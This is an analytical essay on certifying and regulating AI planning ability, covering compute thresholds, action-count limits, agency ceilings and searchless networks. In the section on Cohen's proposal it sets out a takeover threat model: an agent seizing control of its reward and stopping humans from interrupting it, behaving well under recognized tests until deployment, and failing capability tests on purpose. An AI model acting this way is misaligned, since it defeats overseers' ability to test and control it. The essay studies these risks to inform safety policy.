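Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a version of this point about training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually earn the same reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the two goals differ in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training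 accepts any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, training can settle on the corner-seeking mouse. Training can instead minimize the largest shortfall from the best possible score in any maze. A policy within ε of the best on this measure stays within ε of the best possible score on any mix of mazes from the same set.

In experiments on this game and on a version of Keys and Chests, ordinary training on random mazes produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about one maze in ten separated the goals. In a third game, one in a hundred was enough. Training against an adversary that picked the mazes with the largest shortfall usually did better, but it had trouble when mazes that separated the goals were so rare that the adversary rarely or never found one. In Keys and Chests, one adversarial method did worse than training on random mazes, because it estimated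 the best possible score from the agent's own past results and the agent rarely did well on those mazes by chance.

Someone checking a competence limit must hunt in a similar way, but for a goal that the system reaches unexpectedly well. Finding goals on which it does badly proves little. Lu and colleagues show that if a policy is suboptimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate δ below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it does worse than δ allows. Such a policy will therefore always do badly on some goal, but ability is uneven, so a certificate that inferred a general limit from a few hard goals would overlook the goals on which the system does well.

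Proof could in principle replace the hunt, but general proofs about every goal are not feasible for large networks. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no certification method fixed in advance is guaranteed to apply to whatever agent it is given, even a trivially safe one. Safety can be decided for agents with bounded memory and computation, but the only procedure the paper gives is to simulate them. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) illustrates how hard exact guarantees are to obtain. Its method took 40 seconds to prove a claim about every possible six-symbol input to a tiny transformer, eight numbers wide. With eight-symbol inputs, the method's bounds were too loose to prove anything.

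### Whether the result depends on the observer

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that anybody can measure goals or plans from behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition on which a system has a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that goal. One example is a mouse in a grid that may or may not want cheese. If the grid has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting some, so a mouse that wanders at random perfectly fits the assumption that it wants cheese. Another problem is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour, and we may be unable to tell which from the match. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures reveal how well a model fits a system, not an objective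 property of the system.

They also tested whether a network's goal can be found in its weights. They trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside networks in general, since the Sokoban researchers succeeded by reading a network's activity while it played, but it shows that a goal may have no single recognizable form in the weights.

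Most of this criticism doesn't apply to a competence claim, because the claim is about specified tasks. Observers can test whether a mouse can reach the cheese within, say, twenty moves without deciding whether it wants the cheese, and two observers who agree on the maze and the move limit will agree on the answer. Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a method that first estimates what an agent can do and then measures how much of that ability it uses. A competence certificate requires only the first step, but the tester must still get the system to try, because a mouse that isn't hungry looks much like one that can't find the cheese.

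The certificate still depends on the observer's choices, since somebody has to specify G, the unit of length, and the measure of distance. But those choices are written in the certificate, where other people can dispute them, whereas a score for goal-directedness leaves them hidden in the model that produced it. The drawback is that the certificate covers nothing outside G. The developers of the lunar lander would have included landing pads in G, but they might not have thought to include craters.

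## The case for limiting what is built or how long it runs

Both certificates require someone to understand a finished system, either by reading its weights or measuring its abilities. Some researchers expect both methods to fail on very capable systems. They would rather limit something people can count, such as the computation a developer uses for training or the number of actions a system takes before a person checks on it.

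### Agents that nobody can safely test

The most drastic proposal is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*. It would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

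Cohen applies this definition to more than search, even though it mentions a preference between plans. In a 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast, he gave reinforcement learning over long horizons as the central example. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. A heuristic bundle produced by such training would presumably fall under the definition even if it compared no plans, because developers had optimized it for competence at long-term goals. A regulator could learn how it was optimized from training records, without reading the weights.

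The argument for danger starts with an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible over a long period, while people can withhold the reward. If the agent could seize control of whatever supplies the reward, it would collect more, and anyone who might interrupt it would be a threat. An agent that cares only about the next minute has much less to gain from this. Cohen's fuller version assumes that the agent forms theories about the world at least as well as people do, seeks information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, cannot rule out that tampering with its reward signal would bring more reward, and can experiment with that signal at little loss to itself. It also assumes that there is some course of action the agent could expect to give it control. Training may instead leave a network with some other goal, as it did with the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues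 studied. Such an agent might ignore the reward signal but would still have a reason to stop people from taking its keys. Cohen and colleagues think the incentive applies to long-term planning agents in general.

The same long horizon undermines the tests. Testers cannot give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control, because it might succeed. They can stage a false one, but if the agent recognizes the test, its long horizon gives it a reason to behave well until people deploy it, as in the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Cohen thinks that even hundreds of papers showing that staged tests work on the best current agents would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognizes such a test.

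Competence certificates inherit part of the problem, because an agent with a reason to look harmless may also have a reason to look incapable.

Cohen and colleagues would therefore count a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, whether or not anybody has observed them. They also call for mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen accepts that the rule would catch harmless systems, and would relax it once researchers can tell which agents would decline a chance to escape.

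Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because even a perfect imitation of a human chooses actions only about as well as the human does. He concedes that a network may need superhuman skill to predict exactly what a person would write, and that further training might redirect that skill to another objective. The exemption may also cover fewer systems than it once did. In 2024, Cohen described language models as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) called reinforcement learning the dominant method for scaling up the computation that models use at run time.

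Cohen has also proposed an agent that avoids a long planning horizon. It works with one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. It may be able to predict how its actions would affect the world outside, but those effects come too late to change its reward. It could still advise the person in the room, but it would be inconvenient for jobs that require constant contact with the economy.

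### Computation as a stand-in for planning ability

A ban based on resources needs a way to measure them. The usual measure is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers in a training run. Developers can estimate it before they start, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that computing power is easy to detect, that governments can deny people access to it, and that few companies make the chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since repealed, required companies to report models above 10^26. Neither rule bans models above its threshold. Cohen would use a threshold to forbid some systems, but he was vague about the number, suggesting 10 to the "20 something" or perhaps "30 something".

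*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends triggering a pause in development with a threshold rather than with tests for particular dangerous abilities, because such tests miss failures that nobody has thought of. It also recommends adjusting the threshold over time with broad tests of ability and having an expert panel revise it.

The threshold therefore depends on testing more than it first appears to, because somebody needs grounds for believing that systems below it cannot do the dangerous thing. In the notation used for competence certificates, the belief is that P(success on g) ≤ ε for every dangerous goal g and every system that anybody could train with less than X FLOP. This claim covers systems that nobody has built yet, so it is much broader than a certificate for one system, but the evidence for it comes from tests on the few systems that exist.

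New techniques can make training computation a poor guide to what a system can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the system answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it makes many attempts or reasons at length. These figures show how large the gap could be, but they are not measurements. The existing thresholds the paper surveys all count training computation and ignore computation at run time. The million-step Tower of Hanoi run reached its length through repeated calls to a small model, with no further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can distil a large model by training a smaller one to reproduce its answers, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation.

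Developers could also split a large training run across many small clusters. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if dangerous models require large clusters of chips that governments monitor and models below the threshold remain harmless. Splitting the run would break the first condition even if the total computation stayed high. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of clusters or limiting their memory, but a lower size limit makes monitoring harder and more intrusive.

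For these reasons, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses training computation to set the lowest risk tier a system can have, never the highest. A large training run is a reason for caution, but a small one does not show that a system is safe. A ban that exempts every system below a computation threshold relies on the assumption that systems with small training runs are safe.

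One fix is to count both training and run-time computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a developer who uses a hundredth of the computation in training and a hundred times as much at run time gets the same score as before, which fits the illustration in *Beyond Training*.

Osogami (2025), in *Position*, explains why run-time computation is difficult to count. Models vary greatly in how much they need, and OpenAI designed one of its reasoning models, o1-mini, to reason at low cost. It is also unclear where a run begins and ends if an agent stores its results for later, keeps learning, or works with other agents. An agent can also work out a plan slowly once, retrain itself on the result, and then produce the whole sequence in a single step. This amortizes its search, so it uses less run-time computation but can still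 do everything it could do before.

### Allowing one more action at a time

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead regulate the actions an agent takes without human intervention, regardless of how its developers built it. Developers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out those that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A few harmless actions in a row are probably still harmless, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions is harmless when an agent has optimized it.

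Many safety methods judge an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it. Osogami considers this impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody knows which features of the world to monitor and an agent observes very little of it. He proposes limiting the number of actions, which anybody can count. Under his simplest rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk from any starting state that normally occurs. After T actions, an agent must stop or consult a person. Developers would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

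Agents that work together share one count, taken over the network of all their actions, so they cannot evade the limit by dividing a job. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

### What the step from T − 1 to T assumes

The formal version begins with an unknown danger score h(z) for each sequence z. A sequence is acceptable if h(z) ≤ 0. Osogami assumes that the score changes no faster than the distance between sequences, so |h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ dist(z, z′). A sequence is strongly acceptable if every sequence within some margin m of it is acceptable, and the starting set consists of sequences known to have h(z₀) ≤ −m. For any z within m of one of these,

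h(z) ≤ h(z₀) + dist(z, z₀) ≤ −m + m = 0,

so z is acceptable. In his example, the starting set contains the sequences of up to 1,000 actions, distance is the difference in length, and m = 1. The rule therefore permits 1,001 actions.

The algebra is right, but if distance depends only on length, two sequences of the same length are at distance zero and must have the same danger score. A thousand routine web searches would then be as dangerous as a thousand steps of a cyberattack. Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct proxy for risk. It would be better to count the changes between two sequences, as the novelty limit on Tower of Hanoi plans does. The same conclusion follows, because every sequence of 1,001 actions is one addition away from its own first 1,000. The assumption is then that one more action can raise the danger by at most one unit.

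The term "strongly acceptable" raises a harder problem. A sequence of T − 1 actions is strongly acceptable only if all its neighbours are acceptable, and its neighbours include the sequences of T actions that extend it. So knowing that the shorter sequences are strongly acceptable requires already knowing that the longer ones are acceptable. In practice, people have a record of shorter sequences that did no harm, which is evidence that those sequences are acceptable but does not show whether their neighbours are too.

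Suppose that finishing a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi set off an explosion, and agents always started from a full tower on another peg. The explosion would take at least 1,023 moves, so any number of 1,022-move tests would find nothing wrong, and the rule would then allow 1,023 moves. Osogami defends the rule by saying that developers should exclude individually dangerous actions, but the last move only shifts the smallest disk, a move the agent would already have made 511 times without harm.

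Testing from every normal starting state would help if some tests began with a nearly finished tower, because a short sequence of actions would then set off the explosion. It would not help if the world could get that close to disaster only through a long sequence of the agent's own actions. Osogami acknowledges that his rule depends on each permitted sequence ending in a state from which no single further action is catastrophic, and that only empirical study can establish whether this holds.

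Gathering enough evidence is also difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in a million ends in serious harm, a regulator needs about three million runs without any. Raising the limit from 100 actions to 1,000, one action at a time, would then take about 2.7 billion runs. Osogami intends his rule to be slow, and a regulator could take bigger steps by assuming a bigger margin. However, the runs cover only the sequences of actions that the tested agents chose, and a more capable agent might choose others. An agent of the kind that worries Cohen could also behave well until the limit gave it enough actions to succeed, much like the agents Osogami mentions that act harmlessly until a date fixed in advance.

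OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a failure of this general kind. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of misbehaviour that its tests had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The model was new as well as long-running, so length may not be the only cause. OpenAI takes the episode as support for releasing systems gradually and learning from what happens, which is reasonable for this type of failure. But that approach works only if the first failure at each new length is small enough to learn from, and in the tower example the first failure is the explosion.

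Even a sound rule would depend on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and not the words a model generates while it reasons. But one call can start a program that makes a thousand more. An agent could also finish a plan of any length in permitted pieces if a person approved each request to continue without looking closely. Osogami leaves open which actions to count and how to make agents reliably stop.

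Osogami's rule limits how much of a plan an agent carries out by itself, not which plans it can find. An agent restricted to 50 actions might still plan 5,000 actions ahead and hand the plan to a person. A competence certificate on planning length would cover that case, but unlike Osogami's rule, it would require a list of goals and evidence about the agent's ability.

### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting a system's agency, which they consider separate from its intelligence. They define the agency of a system built on a language model along three dimensions: how rigidly it keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking a person, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. Regulators could then set different limits for different uses or a hard ceiling for all systems,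 and insurers could charge more for agents with high agency scores.

The measurement would use probes, the same kind of simple classifier that researchers used on the Sokoban network. For each dimension, one probe would measure the level of agency from the model's internal activity. A second would supply a direction in that activity, and the system would add more or less of that direction until the first probe's score reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers built similar controls for a chatbot's internal representation of its user, including age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph report no experiment on agency and say their approach still needs empirical validation.

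Supporters of a ceiling on probe readings hope that monitoring internal activity will be harder to fool than monitoring outputs. But a low reading proves little if the probe is looking in the wrong place, as it was in the first search for competing plans in the Sokoban network. A probe is especially likely to miss persistence when a network is a bundle of heuristics. Such a network might keep trying because hundreds of separate rules each respond to a different obstacle, with no common signal for persistence that could be read or turned down. The same score in two models also need not mean that they are equally persistent, because one unit is a standard deviation of the probe's readings on a set of calibration tasks.

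A low-agency system may also be very good at planning. If it never acts without permission but answers any request with an excellent plan, it could meet the ceiling and still give a malicious user what he needs. A competence certificate that covered harmful plans would exclude this system. The ceiling would also allow a great deal of useful advice.

### One night's work under each limit

The drawbacks of these limits are easiest to compare on a single job. Suppose a firm wants an agent to check 5,000 invoices overnight, with two calls to other software for each. A limit of 1,000 consecutive actions would make it stop and call a person nine times, although the last thousand actions are no more dangerous than the first. A low ceiling on independent operation might make it ask about every ambiguous invoice. The ban proposed by Cohen and colleagues would apply even to a job this routine. If developers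 had trained the agent for long-term goals with more than the permitted resources, the ban would rule it out, and a less capable agent would have to do the work.

If a competence certificate's list of forbidden goals covers only things like taking over other computers, the agent can still check invoices until morning. But somebody must first show that the agent is unable to take over other computers, and if Cohen is right, a capable agent has good reason to fail a test of that ability on purpose.

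## Whether networks without search stay within what they were trained on

A network can go beyond its training by carrying out longer plans, reaching goals it was not trained to reach, or coping with unfamiliar situations, and success at one of these does not imply success at another. If a network without search could do only what it had practised, a certificate that it contains no search would also limit its competence. Developers could then work out that limit from the training data and would not need to test for hidden abilities.

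### Longer plans

In Blocksworld, a standard test problem for planning programs, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time between a table and several towers until they stand in a required arrangement. A program can solve the problem for any number of blocks by putting every block on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, and each move takes two actions (picking up and putting down), so 500 blocks need at most 2,000 actions.

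Blocksworld belongs to classical planning, in which a program receives an exact logical description of its problem. A domain defines which kinds of relations and actions exist, and an instance specifies the objects, the starting arrangement and the goal. A general policy is a single policy that solves every instance of a domain without search, as the Blocksworld recipe does.

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained networks to discover such policies. During training, a search algorithm guided by the network's scores tried to solve practice instances, and the scores were then adjusted to fit what the search had found. At test time the researchers could switch the search off, so that the network took the action it scored highest. Strictly, this might count as a search one move deep, as would the behavior of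 almost any network that ranks its possible actions.

The researchers used ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where the test instances are far larger than the training instances. Each domain has 90 test instances. The plan lengths below come from the competition's example solutions, which may not be the shortest.

| Domain | Longest example plan in training | Longest example plan in testing | Solved without search | Solved with search |
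|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 102 | 1,786 | 100% | 79% |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 24 | 1,361 | 100% | 98% |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 80 | 831 | 100% | 27% |
| Ferry (carrying cars by boat) | 51 | 3,895 | 87% | 77% |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 57 | 1,083 | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 105 | 3,398 | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 22 | 10,546 | 14% | 32% |

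The Blocksworld network was trained on instances with at most 29 blocks, yet it solved every test instance, including one with 488. In Satellite and Rovers, two other domains, the networks solved only 61 and 24 per cent of test instances. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute these failures to a known limit on which situations this type of network can tell apart. That limit comes from the network's design, and adding search would not remove it.

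Search often made the results worse. It was limited to 10,000 steps or one hour per instance, and it ran out on large instances because they offer so many actions. One instance in the Childsnack domain offers 46.7 million actions before the first move. The networks were also better at ranking the actions available in one situation than at comparing situations from different parts of a search. In most of these domains, a rule against search would therefore have excluded the weaker planner and allowed the stronger one.

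A network may still search internally when the search around it is switched off. Researchers have found look-ahead inside a chess network that, like the Blocksworld network, chooses each move in one pass. However, the Blocksworld network uses the same number of layers regardless of the number of blocks, so it is very unlikely to be working through a 1,786-step plan before each action. The recipe is also proof that Blocksworld can be solved without search at any size.

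### From near goals to far ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) explains when practice on short tasks is enough for long ones. It studies policies that receive a target state and try to reach it. The paper defines a policy as generalizing over the horizon if training it on nearby goals makes it better at reaching distant ones.

Suppose the policy relies on an estimate d(s, g) of how far state g is from state s, and always takes the action that leaves the least distance to go. Suppose also that the estimate respects the triangle inequality, so that going directly is never longer than going through some waypoint w:

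d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

Such a policy can take the same action toward a distant goal as it would toward a waypoint on the best route there. If it acts optimally for every pair of states less than c apart, it also acts optimally for goals up to 2c away, because it can reach a waypoint about halfway and then the goal. Repeating this argument extends its range to 4c, 8c and so on, until it covers every pair of states. Training it only on short tasks therefore doesn't limit the length of the plans it can carry out.

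The theorem requires the policy to handle short trips from every state, and Myers and colleagues make no claim about states not covered in training. A policy that treats goals and waypoints differently may be optimal up to some distance and fail just beyond it.

Real networks only approximate all this, so Myers and colleagues measured the fraction η of its success rate that a policy keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method designed around the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for methods that measured ordinary straight-line distance between internal representations. If a policy always succeeds up to some starting distance, and η stays constant, its success summed over all distances is at least

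1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

At η = 0.1 the sum is 1.125, only slightly more than it is for a policy that always fails beyond the starting distance. At η = 0.5 or above, the sum is infinite. A policy with η = 0.8 would still reach 11 per cent of goals 1,024 times as far away as those it always reaches.

Nobody has shown that η stays constant over such distances. In the larger experiments, simulated robots trained on goals up to 10 metres away were tested on goals up to 50 metres away. The method designed around the triangle inequality again kept more of its success than a standard one, but no method generalized perfectly. These results are good evidence that a system's maximum horizon can't be inferred from its training tasks, but much weaker evidence that the horizon is unlimited.

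### Errors that add up and errors that don't

The usual reason to expect short horizons is that small errors compound. If a system makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of success is 50 per cent after 69 steps, 37 per cent after 100 and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models solving a Rubik's Cube. An evaluator could try to build a competence certificate the same way, by measuring e on short tasks and calculating the length beyond which success becomes unlikely.

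The calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the system corrects 90 per cent of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1 per cent, and success halves after about 693 steps instead of 69. If it corrects 99 per cent, success halves after about 6,930 steps, so its horizon is a hundred times longer even though its skill at each step is the same. Voting did this in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run by rejecting wrong answers before they became moves.

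The limit disappears if mistakes only cause delay. Suppose a goal is 1,000 steps away. A correct step brings the system one step closer, a wrong step moves it one step further away, and the system looks at the actual situation before each step. If one step in a hundred is wrong, the system gets 0.98 steps closer per action on average. It is certain to arrive eventually, after about 1,020 actions on average.

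A system can correct its own mistake without search and without detecting that it made one. For example, a Blocksworld policy that moves any misplaced block to the table will do so whether the block started out misplaced or the policy misplaced it.

Every turn of a Rubik's Cube can be reversed, so a solver can recover from a bad move. The method in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) learns to represent how far apart states are in time, and can then pick moves greedily without search. It solved every scrambled cube in fewer than 6,000 moves, and in about 400 on average. A beginner's method takes about 100, and an optimal solver never needs more than 26. Adding search reduced the number of cubes solved. A language model that writes out a whole solution without seeing the cube cannot recover this way, so the argument that errors multiply applies to it much more directly.

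In Sokoban, by contrast, some mistakes cannot be undone. This probably contributes to the low success rate in the table, though Sokoban is also a hard problem, and nobody expects a perfect general policy for it. On a set of 1,000 smaller levels, the network trained by Aichmüller and colleagues solved 681 without search and all 1,000 with it. Anyone who wants to use an error rate to certify that a system has a short horizon therefore has to show that the dangerous tasks contain mistakes that cannot be undone, and how often the system makes them.

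A system can also complete a task that was absent from its training data if someone breaks the task into parts that were present. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyzes this for language models. An office job might consist of extracting a field, transforming a record, calling a known operation, checking an intermediate result and combining the answers. The whole job may have zero probability in the training data, although each part is common. The paper bounds the final error by the errors accumulated over the steps, so one unfamiliar or unstable part can limit the whole job. The actual error may be smaller than this bound, especially if one part of the job is to check the others.

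They take the breakdown as given and do not ask how a model would find it. A network without search might never produce a dangerous plan of forty familiar steps on its own, yet could reliably carry it out if a person or another model supplied it. A competence certificate would have to cover cases where the network gets such help, whereas a certificate that the network contains no search would still be true while it carried out the plan.

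### Goals that nobody trained for

The rule program for the Tower of Hanoi cannot aim at a new target because it does not take a target as input. Many networks do, and in the mazes of Brown and Young, networks chose consistently among objects they were never trained to reach. Forward-backward representations go much further. This method trains one agent without any particular goal and then gives it a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state.

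The agent trains on a record of which states followed which actions, with no rewards. It learns two functions. B(s′) turns a state s′ into a vector (a list of numbers). F(s, a, z) turns the current state s, an action a and a vector z that represents a task into another vector of the same length. Training adjusts both functions until F(s, a, z)·B(s′), the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, approximates how often the agent will visit s′ if it takes action a now and then follows its policy for task z. Later visits count for less, and the estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the record.

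When given a reward r(s), the agent computes z by averaging r(s)B(s) over states from the record. In each state, it takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.

The rule works because the expected total reward is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, added over all states. Writing the visits as F(s, a, z)·B(s′) and averaging over the record gives

average of F(s, a, z)·B(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·(average of B(s′) r(s′)) = F(s, a, z)·z.

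Since F doesn't depend on s′, it can come outside the average, and the sum over all future states collapses into one product.

For example, an agent in the middle of a three-square corridor can step left, step right or stay, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. With only three squares, B can be chosen so that z lists the reward on each square and F lists the discounted visits to each. If the rewards are 1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 2 on the right, z is (1, 0, 2). If the agent steps right and stays there, F is (0, 0, 10) and the score is 20. If it steps left first and then follows its policy for this task, which heads right, F is (1, 0.9, 8.1) and the score is 17.2, so it steps right. If someone changes the rewards to (3, 0, 0), stepping left scores 30 and stepping right scores 24.3, so the agent steps left without further training.

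Larger environments have too many states for such lists, so F and B compress them into shorter vectors and the scores become approximate. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the theoretical result that exact functions would give the optimal score for any bounded reward. The implementation in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a policy network and plain feedforward networks, in which information passes through once without looping back. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this field partly by the absence of planning at test time.

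Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested the method on a standard set of control tasks. With a good record of experience, it reached 85 per cent of the performance of agents trained on the test rewards. Performance depends heavily on the quality of the record, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that errors can arise when training has to extrapolate beyond the recorded data.

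It is debatable how new these goals are. Training draws many vectors z, so the agent practises a wide range of tasks that no person chose. If all of these count as trained goals, a limit on unseen goals rules out almost nothing. If only goals that the developers named count, the limit rules out nearly everything and the agent breaks it at once. In either case, the absence of search gives no protection. F is also close to a world model, because it records where each action tends to lead.

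One remaining limit is that the reward depends only on the current state, so a single z cannot express "fetch the key, then go to the door" unless the state records whether the agent has the key. If the state doesn't record this, the agent has a goal depth of one until a person or a simple program swaps z after the agent reaches the first goal.

### Unfamiliar positions in chess

The most detailed evidence about unfamiliar situations comes from chess networks that play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained transformers on positions from ten million online games, in which the conventional engine Stockfish had scored each legal move. The trained network scores the legal moves itself and plays the one it scores highest. As Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation*,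 the strongest version was rated 2,895 against people in fast online games but 2,299 in a tournament of engines, so any single figure for its strength is misleading.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested a smaller version of their model on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, which makes memorized openings useless. The model's rating fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Chess960. The gap is only approximate because ratings in the two variants come from different groups of players, but the researchers concluded that the change from standard chess was too large for their models to handle.

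Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a more controlled test. From a set of 528 million positions, they removed the roughly 2.5 million that could arise only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens. They trained a similar network of 270 million weights on the rest, then tested it on the kinds of position they had removed.

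On puzzles, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move 67.7 per cent of the time in the new kinds of position and 70.5 per cent in familiar ones. On ordinary positions, the rate fell from 56.3 per cent in familiar positions to about 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones, although the unfamiliar positions come from later in the game, so the two sets are not perfectly matched. At least 96 per cent of its moves in these tests were still legal. On extreme boards with up to fifteen knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's choice. The network could apply what it had learned about how the pieces move almost anywhere, but its judgement of good moves carried over much less.

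In whole games, the network ranked between the third and fourth weakest settings of Stockfish at standard chess, but between the weakest and second weakest at Chess960. Its rating against the mixture of people and programs on Lichess hardly changed (1,550 and 1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorized openings and lose them in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If that is right, a network without search is at a disadvantage in unfamiliar situations against a system with search, but not much of one against people.

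They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network finished last, but it won 76 of 250 games as Black and only 31 of 250 as White, where it still had to checkmate a king. Horde slightly favours Black, but the network's habit of capturing pieces, learned because it helps toward checkmate, also helped it toward a goal it had not been trained on. A bundle of heuristics can therefore succeed at an unseen goal without representing that goal.

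General language models do worse. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested several on 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 with pieces scattered at random. Move quality fell steadily as the positions became less familiar. On the scattered positions, models using little or no reasoning played no better than random legal moves, and illegal moves became much more frequent although the rules had not changed. Reasoning before answering helped, but each additional word of reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions. The newest model tested dates from February 2026 and ran on its lowest reasoning setting, so these results describe quick answers better than the best that current systems can do.

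Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small language models to name the best chess move. One model, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, found the best move in 81.7 per cent of positions from checkmate puzzles. Another, trained on 54,681 positions from computer chess games, found it in 2.2 per cent and usually failed to produce a legal move. The second model had far fewer positions and a twentieth as much training, so the gap may be due to the amount of training as much as the kind.

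A player without search can also drift into unfamiliar positions by itself. Miłosz and colleagues explain that the strongest such network learned from games played with search, and its weaker moves lead to positions that the searching player would rarely reach. They continued its training on games against itself, without search, for about 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, but it learned no solution to which the original network had given less than about a 5 per cent chance. In 71 per cent of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move had been its second choice. The extra training promoted moves that the network had nearly played, which supports the idea that learned policies stay close to what they learned in training, though only for one network and a short period of training.

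A network can stay close to its training data and still outperform whoever produced it. Mészáros and colleagues cite an experiment in which a transformer trained to predict moves from many people's games played better than any individual player in the collection. It could average out the players' separate mistakes and combine their strengths. This is a reason to doubt that an amortized policy trained on human answers will be only about as good as a human. The other networks here learned partly from search algorithms, so they can repeat discoveries that no person made. Inspecting the finished network for search would not detect this.

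### Which limits the absence of search provides

The absence of search supports a limit on plan length less than it supports other limits. A policy can keep acting as long as its rules apply to each situation it meets, so how long it can continue depends on whether training covered those situations and whether its mistakes can be reversed. Both can be checked without knowing whether the network searches.

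Whether a system can be kept from pursuing goals it didn't see in training depends largely on whether it accepts a goal as input. The rule program does not, and counting its possible positions proves how little it can reach. An agent with forward-backward representations accepts as its goal any reward defined on its environment's states. Developers normally know which kind of system they have built, although almost any request to a language model can serve as a goal.

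There is more evidence for a limit on novelty, because every searchless system tested in chess became weaker in unfamiliar positions. But the decline varied, with one network losing under 3 percentage points on unfamiliar puzzles and roughly 26 on unfamiliar ordinary positions. A certificate needs a distance from the training data beyond which success reliably falls to a stated rate, and nobody has found one.

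If a network uses a fixed amount of computation for each action and nothing around it searches, a faster computer will not improve its choices. This removes one of the original reasons for fearing search. But the certificate would need to specify that the computation is fixed, because the 2024 Sokoban definition of search does not guarantee it.

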